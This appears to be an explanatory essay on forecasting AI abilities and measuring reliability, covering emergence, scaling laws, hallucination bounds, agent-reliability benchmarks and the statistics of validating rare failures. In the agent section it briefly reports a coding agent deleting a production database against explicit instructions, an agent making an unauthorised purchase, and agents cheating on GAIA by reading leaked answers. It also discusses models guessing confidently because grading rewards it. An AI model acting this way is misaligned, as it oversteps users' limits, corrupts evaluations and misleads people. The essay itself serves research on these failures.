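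Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps in ability arise from how performance is measured. They tested four GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement as the models grew. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed cases appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough score.

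Wei and colleagues had already warned that scoring without partial credit could disguise gradual progress, and they showed that loss on six of their tasks was improving while the scores were still flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, since jumps also occurred on classification tasks with no sequence of steps. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice grading can also produce sudden jumps, because a small rise in the probability of the right option can move it from second place to first. On several tasks where Google's LaMDA models seemed to jump, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and the actual outcomes.

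Later experiments still found some jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) finds that performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and C-Eval, a Chinese equivalent, starts to improve only once pre-training loss falls below a certain level. The threshold remains when performance is measured with the Brier score. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that training runs that differ only in their random starting point can fall into two clusters. The average over many runs may then rise gradually with model size, even though the single run a developer trains lands in one cluster or the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains only some of the reported cases, which seems right.

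*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) offers a more theoretical counterexample. It describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. The paper presents this as a very strong argument against the mirage view, but it is weaker than that because Schaeffer and colleagues had said explicitly that they were not claiming emergence never happens. The case is interesting because the threshold is both abrupt and predictable. Someone who understands the mechanism can say how many layers the network needs, even though extrapolating from the scores of shallower networks would not reveal the threshold.

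The dispute also matters less to users than to forecasters. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, so all-or-nothing scoring is the right measure for the person who needs it. A smoother metric gives developers more warning of an ability, but the ability still appears just as abruptly to users.

### How often benchmark scores follow a law

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked whether performance on 46 tasks followed a simple curve when plotted against the models' loss. The tasks came from a 2024 study that had trained models of many sizes. Performance followed such a curve on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, it variously got worse with scale, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

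They also found that a trend could depend on the text used to measure loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on computer code, the order reversed, even though the models and their answers were the same.

The 39% figure comes from one set of experiments and is not a general success rate for forecasting. Some of the irregular results probably reflect a narrow range of models. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first study but not in the second, where the models' losses varied less. CommonsenseQA followed a clean scaling law in the second study, but its results rose and then fell in the first, which used fewer answer choices. Lourie and colleagues say that their finding holds under current practice and that better techniques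 might overcome it.

A common approach predicts the loss on a benchmark's own questions from compute, and then the score from that loss. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, report that recent work has extended prediction beyond loss to some benchmarks, but they describe predicting capabilities, biases, robustness and safety-relevant behaviour as a challenge ahead. They also cite a finding that smooth average loss curves can hide abrupt breakthroughs in particular skills that show up only when researchers split the loss by type of example.

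The most notable recent attempt borrows a method from school exams. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, give each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty z and a sharpness d:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(θ − z)))

With d = 1, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. Once the difficulties have been estimated from earlier models' answers, a few well-chosen questions are enough to estimate a new model's ability. The team found that ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, so they could extend the line to predict a model's ability and convert that ability into a predicted score.

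They tested this on 6,612 snapshots of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 different data mixtures, to predict which of two mixtures would produce the higher-scoring model at 1 billion parameters. Using 50 questions from each of ten benchmarks, about 1.3% of the pool, the method equalled the best conventional one on three benchmarks and beat the alternatives on four. On the remaining three, including BoolQ, there was no usable trend, apparently because the questions were too similar in difficulty to separate stronger models from weaker ones. Ability estimated from an easy science test also predicted the curve on a harder one.

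Truong and colleagues' pre-training experiments mainly forecast a ranking of training data, and their largest model is smaller than the largest one Kaplan trained in 2020. These results do not go as far as Stanford HAI's news article *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (May 2026), which presents the work as a cheaper way to predict how the largest models will scale. Truong and colleagues are more careful than the article, noting that the method needs question difficulties derived from earlier models' answers, which limits it to established benchmarks, and that difficulties found under one test set-up may not carry over to another.

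Developers can forecast benchmark scores when the training recipe stays fixed, the score is continuous and someone has already shown that the trend exists. For a new ability, or a test nobody has run before, they have much less evidence to base a forecast on.

### Why good predictors of text state falsehoods

We could forecast a model's exam scores perfectly and still not know how often it makes things up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Plausible falsehoods like these are called hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, pre-training produces them even when every sentence in the training data is true.

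Their proof compares writing with marking. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones drawn from the training distribution and half random errors. Any language model can sort the pile if it calls a statement valid whenever it gives it a probability above a set threshold. The theorem ties the model's mistakes as a sorter to its mistakes as a writer:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

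V is the largest number of valid answers to any question, E is the smallest number of wrong ones, and δ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the data. For a birthday there are two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so V/E is about 0.5%. If the training data contain nothing about the birthdays of a fifth of the people in the questions, the sorter can do no better than chance on that fifth, so its overall error is at least 10%. The rate at which the model states a wrong birthday must then be at least 19.5% minus δ.

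A model could avoid these errors if δ were large. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" never errs, but it predicts text very badly. If δ were not close to zero, scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would reduce the loss. Training to lower the loss therefore keeps δ small, which makes the errors unavoidable.

To estimate how much the data leave out, Kalai and colleagues use an old idea of Alan Turing's. If 20% of the mentions in a sample are the only mention of their subject, then roughly 20% of further mentions will concern subjects that have not come up at all. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, this gives a second bound:

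error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, and n is the number of examples. The result holds with at least 99% probability. It leads to the paper's slogan that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model (one with no post-training) should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is only approximately true, because when s is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 7.7% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million.

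Neither bound contains the number of parameters, so a larger model trained on the same text has a lower loss but the same limit on facts that the text barely mentions. More text helps only if it repeats the rare facts faster than it introduces new ones. Nobody could have derived this prediction about behaviour from a scaling curve. It comes from a theory of the data, with no account of what happens inside the network.

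An earlier version of the theory, proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover questions or "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the 2023 bound becomes vacuous once the training corpus is large enough, and adds new lower bounds on the hallucination rate.

Other errors have causes that developers can remove. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, partly because the model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spells the word and counts correctly. But reasoning can't recover a birthday that was never in the training data, so a model has to look it up or answer "I don't know".

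### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, and Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A system that answered from a question-answer database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would not hallucinate. They argue that hallucination persists because of how models are graded. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined gave no credit for that answer.

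Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. A threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9, and one of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake).

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. For the remaining 40, one outputs "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets four right.

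| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | −44 |

Accuracy, the usual score, ranks a model that guesses above one that abstains when unsure, so accuracy alone is little guide to whether a model can be trusted with facts. A useful measurement of hallucination has to report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and state whether the model could search the web. The theorem cannot replace such measurements, because the chatbots people use have had post-training, which can change δ, the theorem's measure of miscalibration. For instance, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

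The argument about grading has weaker support than the theorem. It shows that benchmarks create an incentive for confident guessing, but developers can reward honesty in training whatever the leaderboards do. Kalai and colleagues do not test whether a model trained under the new scoring guesses confidently less often. If they are right, though, empirical iteration can make the problem worse, since each round of testing and improvement selects for confident guessing.

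### Safety benchmarks that track capability

TruthfulQA, a widely used test of truthfulness, shows how hard it can be to separate honesty from general ability. Its designers chose questions that GPT-3 tended to get wrong, and GPT-3 models did no better than chance at any size. Among DeepMind's Gopher models, only the largest scored more than 20% above chance, so Wei and colleagues listed truthfulness as an emergent ability. But a higher score could mean that a model is more honest or just that it knows more.

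Richard Ren and colleagues examined this problem across many safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected dozens of models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined each model's scores into a single capability score. To do this, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

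Scores on several benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, closely tracked capability. Scores on tests of social bias and of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, showed little sign of improving with capability. More capable models scored as less safe on a test of hazardous knowledge because they had more of that knowledge. The paper's title is the team's term for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

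Their calibration results depend heavily on the formula used. The Brier score tracked capability closely, whereas a direct measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy did not, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Lower Brier scores are better. A model that gives its answers 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that gives them 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24. The more accurate model gets the better score even though both are perfectly calibrated.

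A close match between truthfulness scores and capability can be good news, because if truthfulness improves as models become more capable, scaling will deliver some of it without special effort. But the correlation alone cannot establish that truthfulness improves, because a benchmark that mostly measures knowledge would show the same pattern. The models compared also differ in post-training as well as scale. Developers most need separate evidence for the properties that do not follow capability, although a faulty test may explain the lack of correlation there too. In September 2026 Stanford HAI reported new research showing that benchmarks for safety, bias and reasoning often do not measure what they claim to.

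## How reliable AI agents have become as they grew more capable

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a company's booking system, to carry out a task over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, an agent may act on a mistake before its user can decide what to do about it. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted an entire production database despite explicit instructions forbidding such changes. Earlier that year a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it spent $31.43 on an order he had not authorised.

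Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that accuracy, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly, is a poor guide to failures like these. They borrowed a broader idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and applied it to 15 models OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but they found that reliability improved only slightly.

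### Twelve metrics on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. People typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. In τ-bench, an agent deals with a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. It passes if the airline's database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team kept only the other 26.

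Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team then reworded the instructions, made some tools fail and changed the format of the data. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. These tests gave twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, mix of actions, order of actions and cost |
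| Robustness (3) | Accuracy with faulty tools, altered formats or reworded instructions, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability (3) | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the breaches are |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three groups. The researchers report safety separately because a rare disaster might barely change the average.

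Outcome consistency is the metric closest to the everyday meaning of "reliable". If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the task's score is (2p − 1)². This is the same as 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p(1 − p) is the variance of a pass-or-fail result and 1/4 is the largest that variance can be. With five attempts, only three scores are possible:

| Successes out of five | Outcome consistency |
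|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

Suppose two agents each try ten tasks five times and succeed in 60% of their attempts. One always completes the same six tasks and always fails the other four, so its consistency is 1. The other succeeds three times out of five on every task, and its consistency is 0.04. A business could give the first agent the six kinds of task it can do and leave the rest to its staff. It could not divide the work this way with the second agent, which at that rate has a 99% chance of completing a given task at least once in five attempts but only an 8% chance of completing it every time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pressed this point on the US standards agency, because a benchmark that reports only accuracy gives both agents the same score.

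### What changed in two years of models

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, covered 14 models. The final version adds GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

The original formula for outcome consistency mistakenly gave a task zero unless all five attempts had the same outcome, so an agent that went from three successes to four got no credit. Under the corrected formula, its score rises from 0.04 to 0.36. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported a range of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, a blog post about the first version. The final range is 0.55 to 0.87, and the corrected formula probably accounts for much of the rise.

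The team also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. The correct answers were in a file the agents could open, some folder names identified the benchmark, and agents often went straight to a website that hosted the answers. The researchers closed all three routes. Newer models may well be better at finding such shortcuts. If so, the leaks would have exaggerated the earlier gains in accuracy. Other faults had lowered accuracy. For example, a missing software component had made the agents fail every task that used an Excel spreadsheet.

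These corrections did not change the general result. The four new models were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but their reliability improved much less. Over the two years, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a blog post by the software vendor causaLens, reports yearly gains on GAIA of about 0.21 for accuracy and 0.03 for reliability. Those figures come from the first version of the analysis, before the team corrected the formula and closed the leaks.

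The overall score combines metrics with very different results. Calibration, the match between an agent's confidence and its success rate, improved noticeably and ranges from 0.36 to 0.93 across the 15 agents. Recent models also broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench. Another language model, GPT-4o, identified the violations from transcripts, so this finding depends on its judgement.

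Discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, improved much less. An agent's discrimination score is the chance that it gives more confidence to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The 15 agents on the Princeton University tracker score between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate agent is at the bottom of that range. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which tasks to check. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, though most agents' confidence there was still close to useless for picking out failures. It stagnated on GAIA and fell in some of the newest models.

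Most agents scored close to 1 for coping with faulty tools, but this is limited evidence of reliability because they encountered few errors. The test program disrupts 20% of tool calls. According to the paper's pseudocode, it then retries each disrupted call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent encounters an error on about 2% of calls. Rewording the instructions was a harder test. It considerably reduced the accuracy of several models, especially on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead to a completely different search.

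Agents that handle emails, calendars and bills were similarly inconsistent on a newer benchmark, ShellBench. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says GPT-6 Astra had the highest score but completed all three identical runs in fewer than half of cases. Its success rate on single runs could still be quite high. If every task had the same chance of success, an agent that succeeded 79% of the time would complete all three runs 49% of the time.

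### Whether reliability really lags behind accuracy

Accuracy and reliability are measured on different scales, so their slopes of 0.21 and 0.03 don't show that accuracy improved seven times as fast. Accuracy is a share of tasks, while the reliability score averages several quantities that have little in common except that they run from 0 to 1. There is no reason to think that a gain of 0.1 means the same on both.

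In the tracker's final results, how far reliability lags behind accuracy depends on how we compare them. The most accurate agent completes 80.0% of tasks and has a reliability of 0.85, while the least accurate completes 16.7% and has a reliability of 0.69. The difference in accuracy is four times the difference in reliability. Reliability lags by much less if we compare how far each agent is from perfect, since the most accurate agent has 76% fewer failures and a 52% smaller shortfall in reliability than the least accurate.

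The breakdown of the score is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. Of the 0.16 difference in reliability between these two agents, about 0.13 comes from predictability and only about 0.03 from consistency and robustness together. For all 15 agents, the predictability score equals the Brier score, which partly rewards accuracy, as the previous section explained. Much of the improvement in reliability may therefore be accuracy counted a second time.

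Outcome consistency can fall as an agent improves. An agent that fails every attempt gets a perfect score, and if it improves until it succeeds half the time on every task, its score falls to zero. The tracker shows a similar pattern. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, the agent with 50.3% accuracy has the lowest score, 0.55, and the four agents with accuracy above 74% have the highest, from 0.81 to 0.87. Some of the apparent lack of progress could therefore come from agents passing through the middle of the accuracy range, and consistency may rise faster from now on.

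The test settings may also have put newer models at a disadvantage. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the models' outputs where they could, but reasoning models don't have that setting, so they ran with their usual randomness. More of the recent models are reasoning models, so this randomness may explain some of the newer models' inconsistency.

The evidence supports the claim that higher accuracy did not bring equal gains in every kind of reliability, but it doesn't establish a precise ratio between the rates of progress in accuracy and reliability.

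### Whether larger models fail more erratically

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied the same issue by splitting a model's error into bias, which repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes. They call the share of error due to variance "incoherence".

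For example, suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A model that always answers 90 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, but its answers average 100, so all of the error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1.

Across the models and tasks tested, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took longer sequences of actions. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy questions, but on hard ones their incoherence stayed about the same or increased. In a simplified experiment with small networks trained to imitate an optimisation procedure, bias fell faster than variance as network size increased.

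The paper concludes that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias contributes 60 units of error and variance 40, incoherence is 40%. If a larger model cuts these to 5 and 10, incoherence rises to 67%, although variance has fallen by three quarters. The result also covers only the errors that models made in these tests, and a model could be erratic in most of its errors but still have one very serious systematic fault.

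Developers can reduce erratic errors more easily, by running a task several times and taking a majority vote. If five independent attempts each have an 80% chance of being right, and all the right answers agree, the vote is right 94% of the time. Voting can't remove an error that every attempt shares. It is also of little use when attempts have consequences, because it can't undo an action such as deleting a database.

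### Time horizons and the cost of higher reliability

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents differently. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours is expected to complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent takes. The 80% horizon is shorter, because agents do better on shorter tasks.

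The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple model of the relationship between the two in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. A task of length h has a 50% chance of success, one twice as long has a 25% chance, and so on. Solving for t gives the horizon for any success rate p:

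t = h × log₂(1/p)

The last column below shows how long each horizon would take to reach the current 50% horizon if all horizons doubled every four months. That rate is in line with the faster estimates for recent models.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 10 hours | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 3.2 hours | 6.5 months |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1.5 hours | 11 months |
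| 99% | 0.0145 | 9 minutes | 24 months |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 52 seconds | 38 months |

The 99% horizon is 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon. It would take just over six doublings to reach the current 50% horizon, which is about two years, or more than three and a half years at a seven-month doubling time.

METR's measurements on the task suite it used in 2025 do not fit the model very well:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, measured | 80% horizon, Ord's model |
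|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 162 min | 32 min | 52 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 27 min | 93 min |

Every measured 80% horizon is shorter than the model predicts. The difference is small for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but for Opus 4.5 the predicted horizon is more than three times the measured one. One likely reason is that some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half its tasks and 20 hours on the rest. Its 50% horizon is then 3.2 hours and its 80% horizon is 41 minutes, a ratio of 0.21 instead of 0.32. Both horizons also have wide margins of error. For Opus 4.5, METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over 20.

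The choice of curve matters even more at 99%. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the logarithm of task length. A curve of this kind through the two measured horizons for Opus 4.5 gives a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds, whereas Ord's formula gives about 4 minutes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same methods give 38 and 51 seconds. The logistic curve therefore implies that the newer, more capable model is less reliable on very short tasks, which is hard to believe. A 99% horizon that comes from extending either curve deserves little weight.

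### The optimists' reply, and what the tests leave out

An optimist can accept all this and still argue that high reliability is only a matter of time. METR found that from 2019 to early 2025 the 80% horizon doubled about as fast as the 50% horizon, roughly every seven months. If the horizons for higher success rates grow at the same pace, agents will go from completing a task half the time to completing it 99% of the time after a fixed delay. In Ord's model, each additional nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes another 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at a four-month doubling time.

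Rabanser and colleagues point out that a straight line through their results would take agents to 100% reliability in three years, but they don't believe it, because they expect each additional nine of reliability to be about as hard as the last. They think high-stakes work without supervision needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before inconsistency stops mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track for that. In Ord's model, though, if horizons double every four months, the 99.999% horizon reaches a given task length a little over five years after the 50% horizon does.

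The reply depends on the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons staying roughly constant. In METR's 2025 results, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon almost 80% longer than that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but its 80% horizon was slightly shorter. METR attributed the difference to Opus doing relatively well on long tasks. One pair of models with wide margins of error can't refute a trend, but it shows that a longer 50% horizon doesn't guarantee more reliability on shorter work.

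Current task suites are too small and contain too many errors to measure very low failure rates. The 26 τ-bench tasks, with five attempts each, give 130 results. An agent that failed 1% of the time would be expected to fail only once or twice, and repeated attempts at one task are not independent evidence about other tasks. If 1% of the answer keys were wrong, a perfect agent would also appear to fail 1% of the time. This kind of testing is far from able to verify aviation's targets for catastrophic failure, which are below one in a billion flight hours. By early 2026, the strongest models were completing so many of the tasks in METR's suite, which originally had 170, that METR's estimates of their time horizons had become very noisy.

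Rabanser and colleagues also tested agents under fairly mild conditions, with ordinary rewording and accidental faults but no people trying to deceive the agent. They used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each benchmark, and a different scaffold could give different results.

Better benchmarks would still not account for differences between users. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a model's reliability varies from user to user, because its chance of failure depends on what each person asks for and how often. GPT-4o, for example, scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions were like those on the first test and 10% like those on the second, it would fail about 13% of the time. If the proportions were reversed, the same model would fail about 41% of the time.

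Software engineers have long known that a developer can fix many faults without making a system noticeably more reliable, which matters for empirical iteration. In a study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

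Zhao therefore distinguishes testing to find faults, which should concentrate on difficult and suspicious cases, from testing to decide whether a system is fit for use, which should reflect what its users will do. Most benchmarks are closer to the first kind. The second kind could support a claim, at 95% confidence, that a particular version of a customer-support system seriously mishandles fewer than 2.5% of billing disputes from a stated group of customers. To make that claim, a company would need to know how those customers phrase their requests and how often each kind of dispute comes up. It would also have to reconsider the claim whenever it changed the model, the instructions or the documents the system consults.

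## How much testing can show about rare failures

The company in the last example could support its claim with a fairly small test. If it draws 119 billing disputes at random from those its customers raise, and the system seriously mishandles none, the company can say with 95% confidence that the system seriously mishandles fewer than 2.5% of such disputes. By the same arithmetic, testing quickly becomes impractical as the tolerable failure rate falls.

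### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n independent trials without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. The bound comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate p, using ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. A hundred clean trials give an upper bound of about 3%, and a million give about 3 in a million. One failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about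 6.3/n.

For a system that runs continuously with a constant failure rate λ, the chance of running t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), and the same steps give a bound of 3/t failures per hour. To support by testing alone a claim that a system meets aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years with one copy, or about 342 years with a thousand copies running at once.

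Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system which just meets the target has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An airliner has many such systems, so the target does not seem too strict. Their figure implies that the fleet flies about 100 million hours in total. Even if it flew all of them without this failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 in 100 million hours, which is still 30 times the target.

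### Debugging and redundancy

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in the same year as Littlewood and Strigini's paper. They worked at NASA, where software was taking over the control of aircraft, and they considered two ways engineers might hope to avoid such long tests.

One was to extrapolate from debugging. The failure rate falls with each fix, and a model fitted to this improvement might predict the reliability of the final version without a long test of it. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment:

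| Bugs removed | Chance of failure per input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.0026 |
| 4 | 0.0021 |
| 5 | 0.0012 |
| 6 | 0.00077 |

On a logarithmic scale these points lie roughly on a straight line, with each fix cutting the failure rate by a factor of about four. To have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second can fail on no more than about 3 inputs in 10^15. Butler and Finelli extended the line and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate. The last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

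This empirical iteration has an excellent trend line but still cannot reach the target in any practical time. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Its mean time to failure grew 3.7-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time grew almost 12-fold. They also warned that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it makes the program. Another long run without a failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix.

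The other hope was redundancy, where three teams write separate versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together about 3 times in 10^12 executions. Engineers could then measure each version's failure rate with a feasible amount of testing and use those rates to calculate how often versions would fail together.

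The difficulty is that versions of a program written by separate teams may not fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this can happen even when the teams share nothing, because some inputs are harder than others. If version A fails on an input, the input is probably hard, so version B is more likely to fail on it too.

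Testing cannot easily detect this kind of dependence when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers would believe the system was far safer than it was. Voting among several AI models raises the same problem, particularly if the models learned from much of the same text.

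### What other evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini did not think testing was the only admissible evidence. They used Bayesian statistics, which combines an observer's prior belief with the data, to work out how much the other evidence would have to contribute. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a thousand faultless hours, the odds of another thousand are even. An observer who wants an even chance of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, has to start out believing almost all of it. In the simplest version of their model, the test raises the median expected life from 999,000 hours to 1,000,000. Nearly all the confidence has to come from somewhere else, and they went through the candidates:

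- **A good record for the method of development.** If a method has produced n sufficiently reliable products out of n, an observer with no prior knowledge should give the next one a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten still leave an 8% chance that the next product falls short, even if it really is like the others.
- **Proof.** A proof can contain mistakes. It also applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.
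- **Small changes to a trusted design.** This works well when engineers understand how the parts interact. In some large programs, the history of fixes reaches a point where the next one is as likely to do harm as good.

Combining these sources gives more confidence than any one of them, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect it to establish a failure rate close to one in a billion. Their more practical advice was to keep critical functions small, simple and separate, so that there is less to validate. Johnson and Butler likewise argued in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only when designers plan for it and keep the number of interacting components in any one reliability model small. A neural network with billions of interacting parameters is very far from this kind of design.

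Another option is to design the wider system so that no single program has to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not allow anyone to assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. Testing the software on 30,000 demands without a failure is enough to support that figure, and separate safety mechanisms can provide the rest of the protection.

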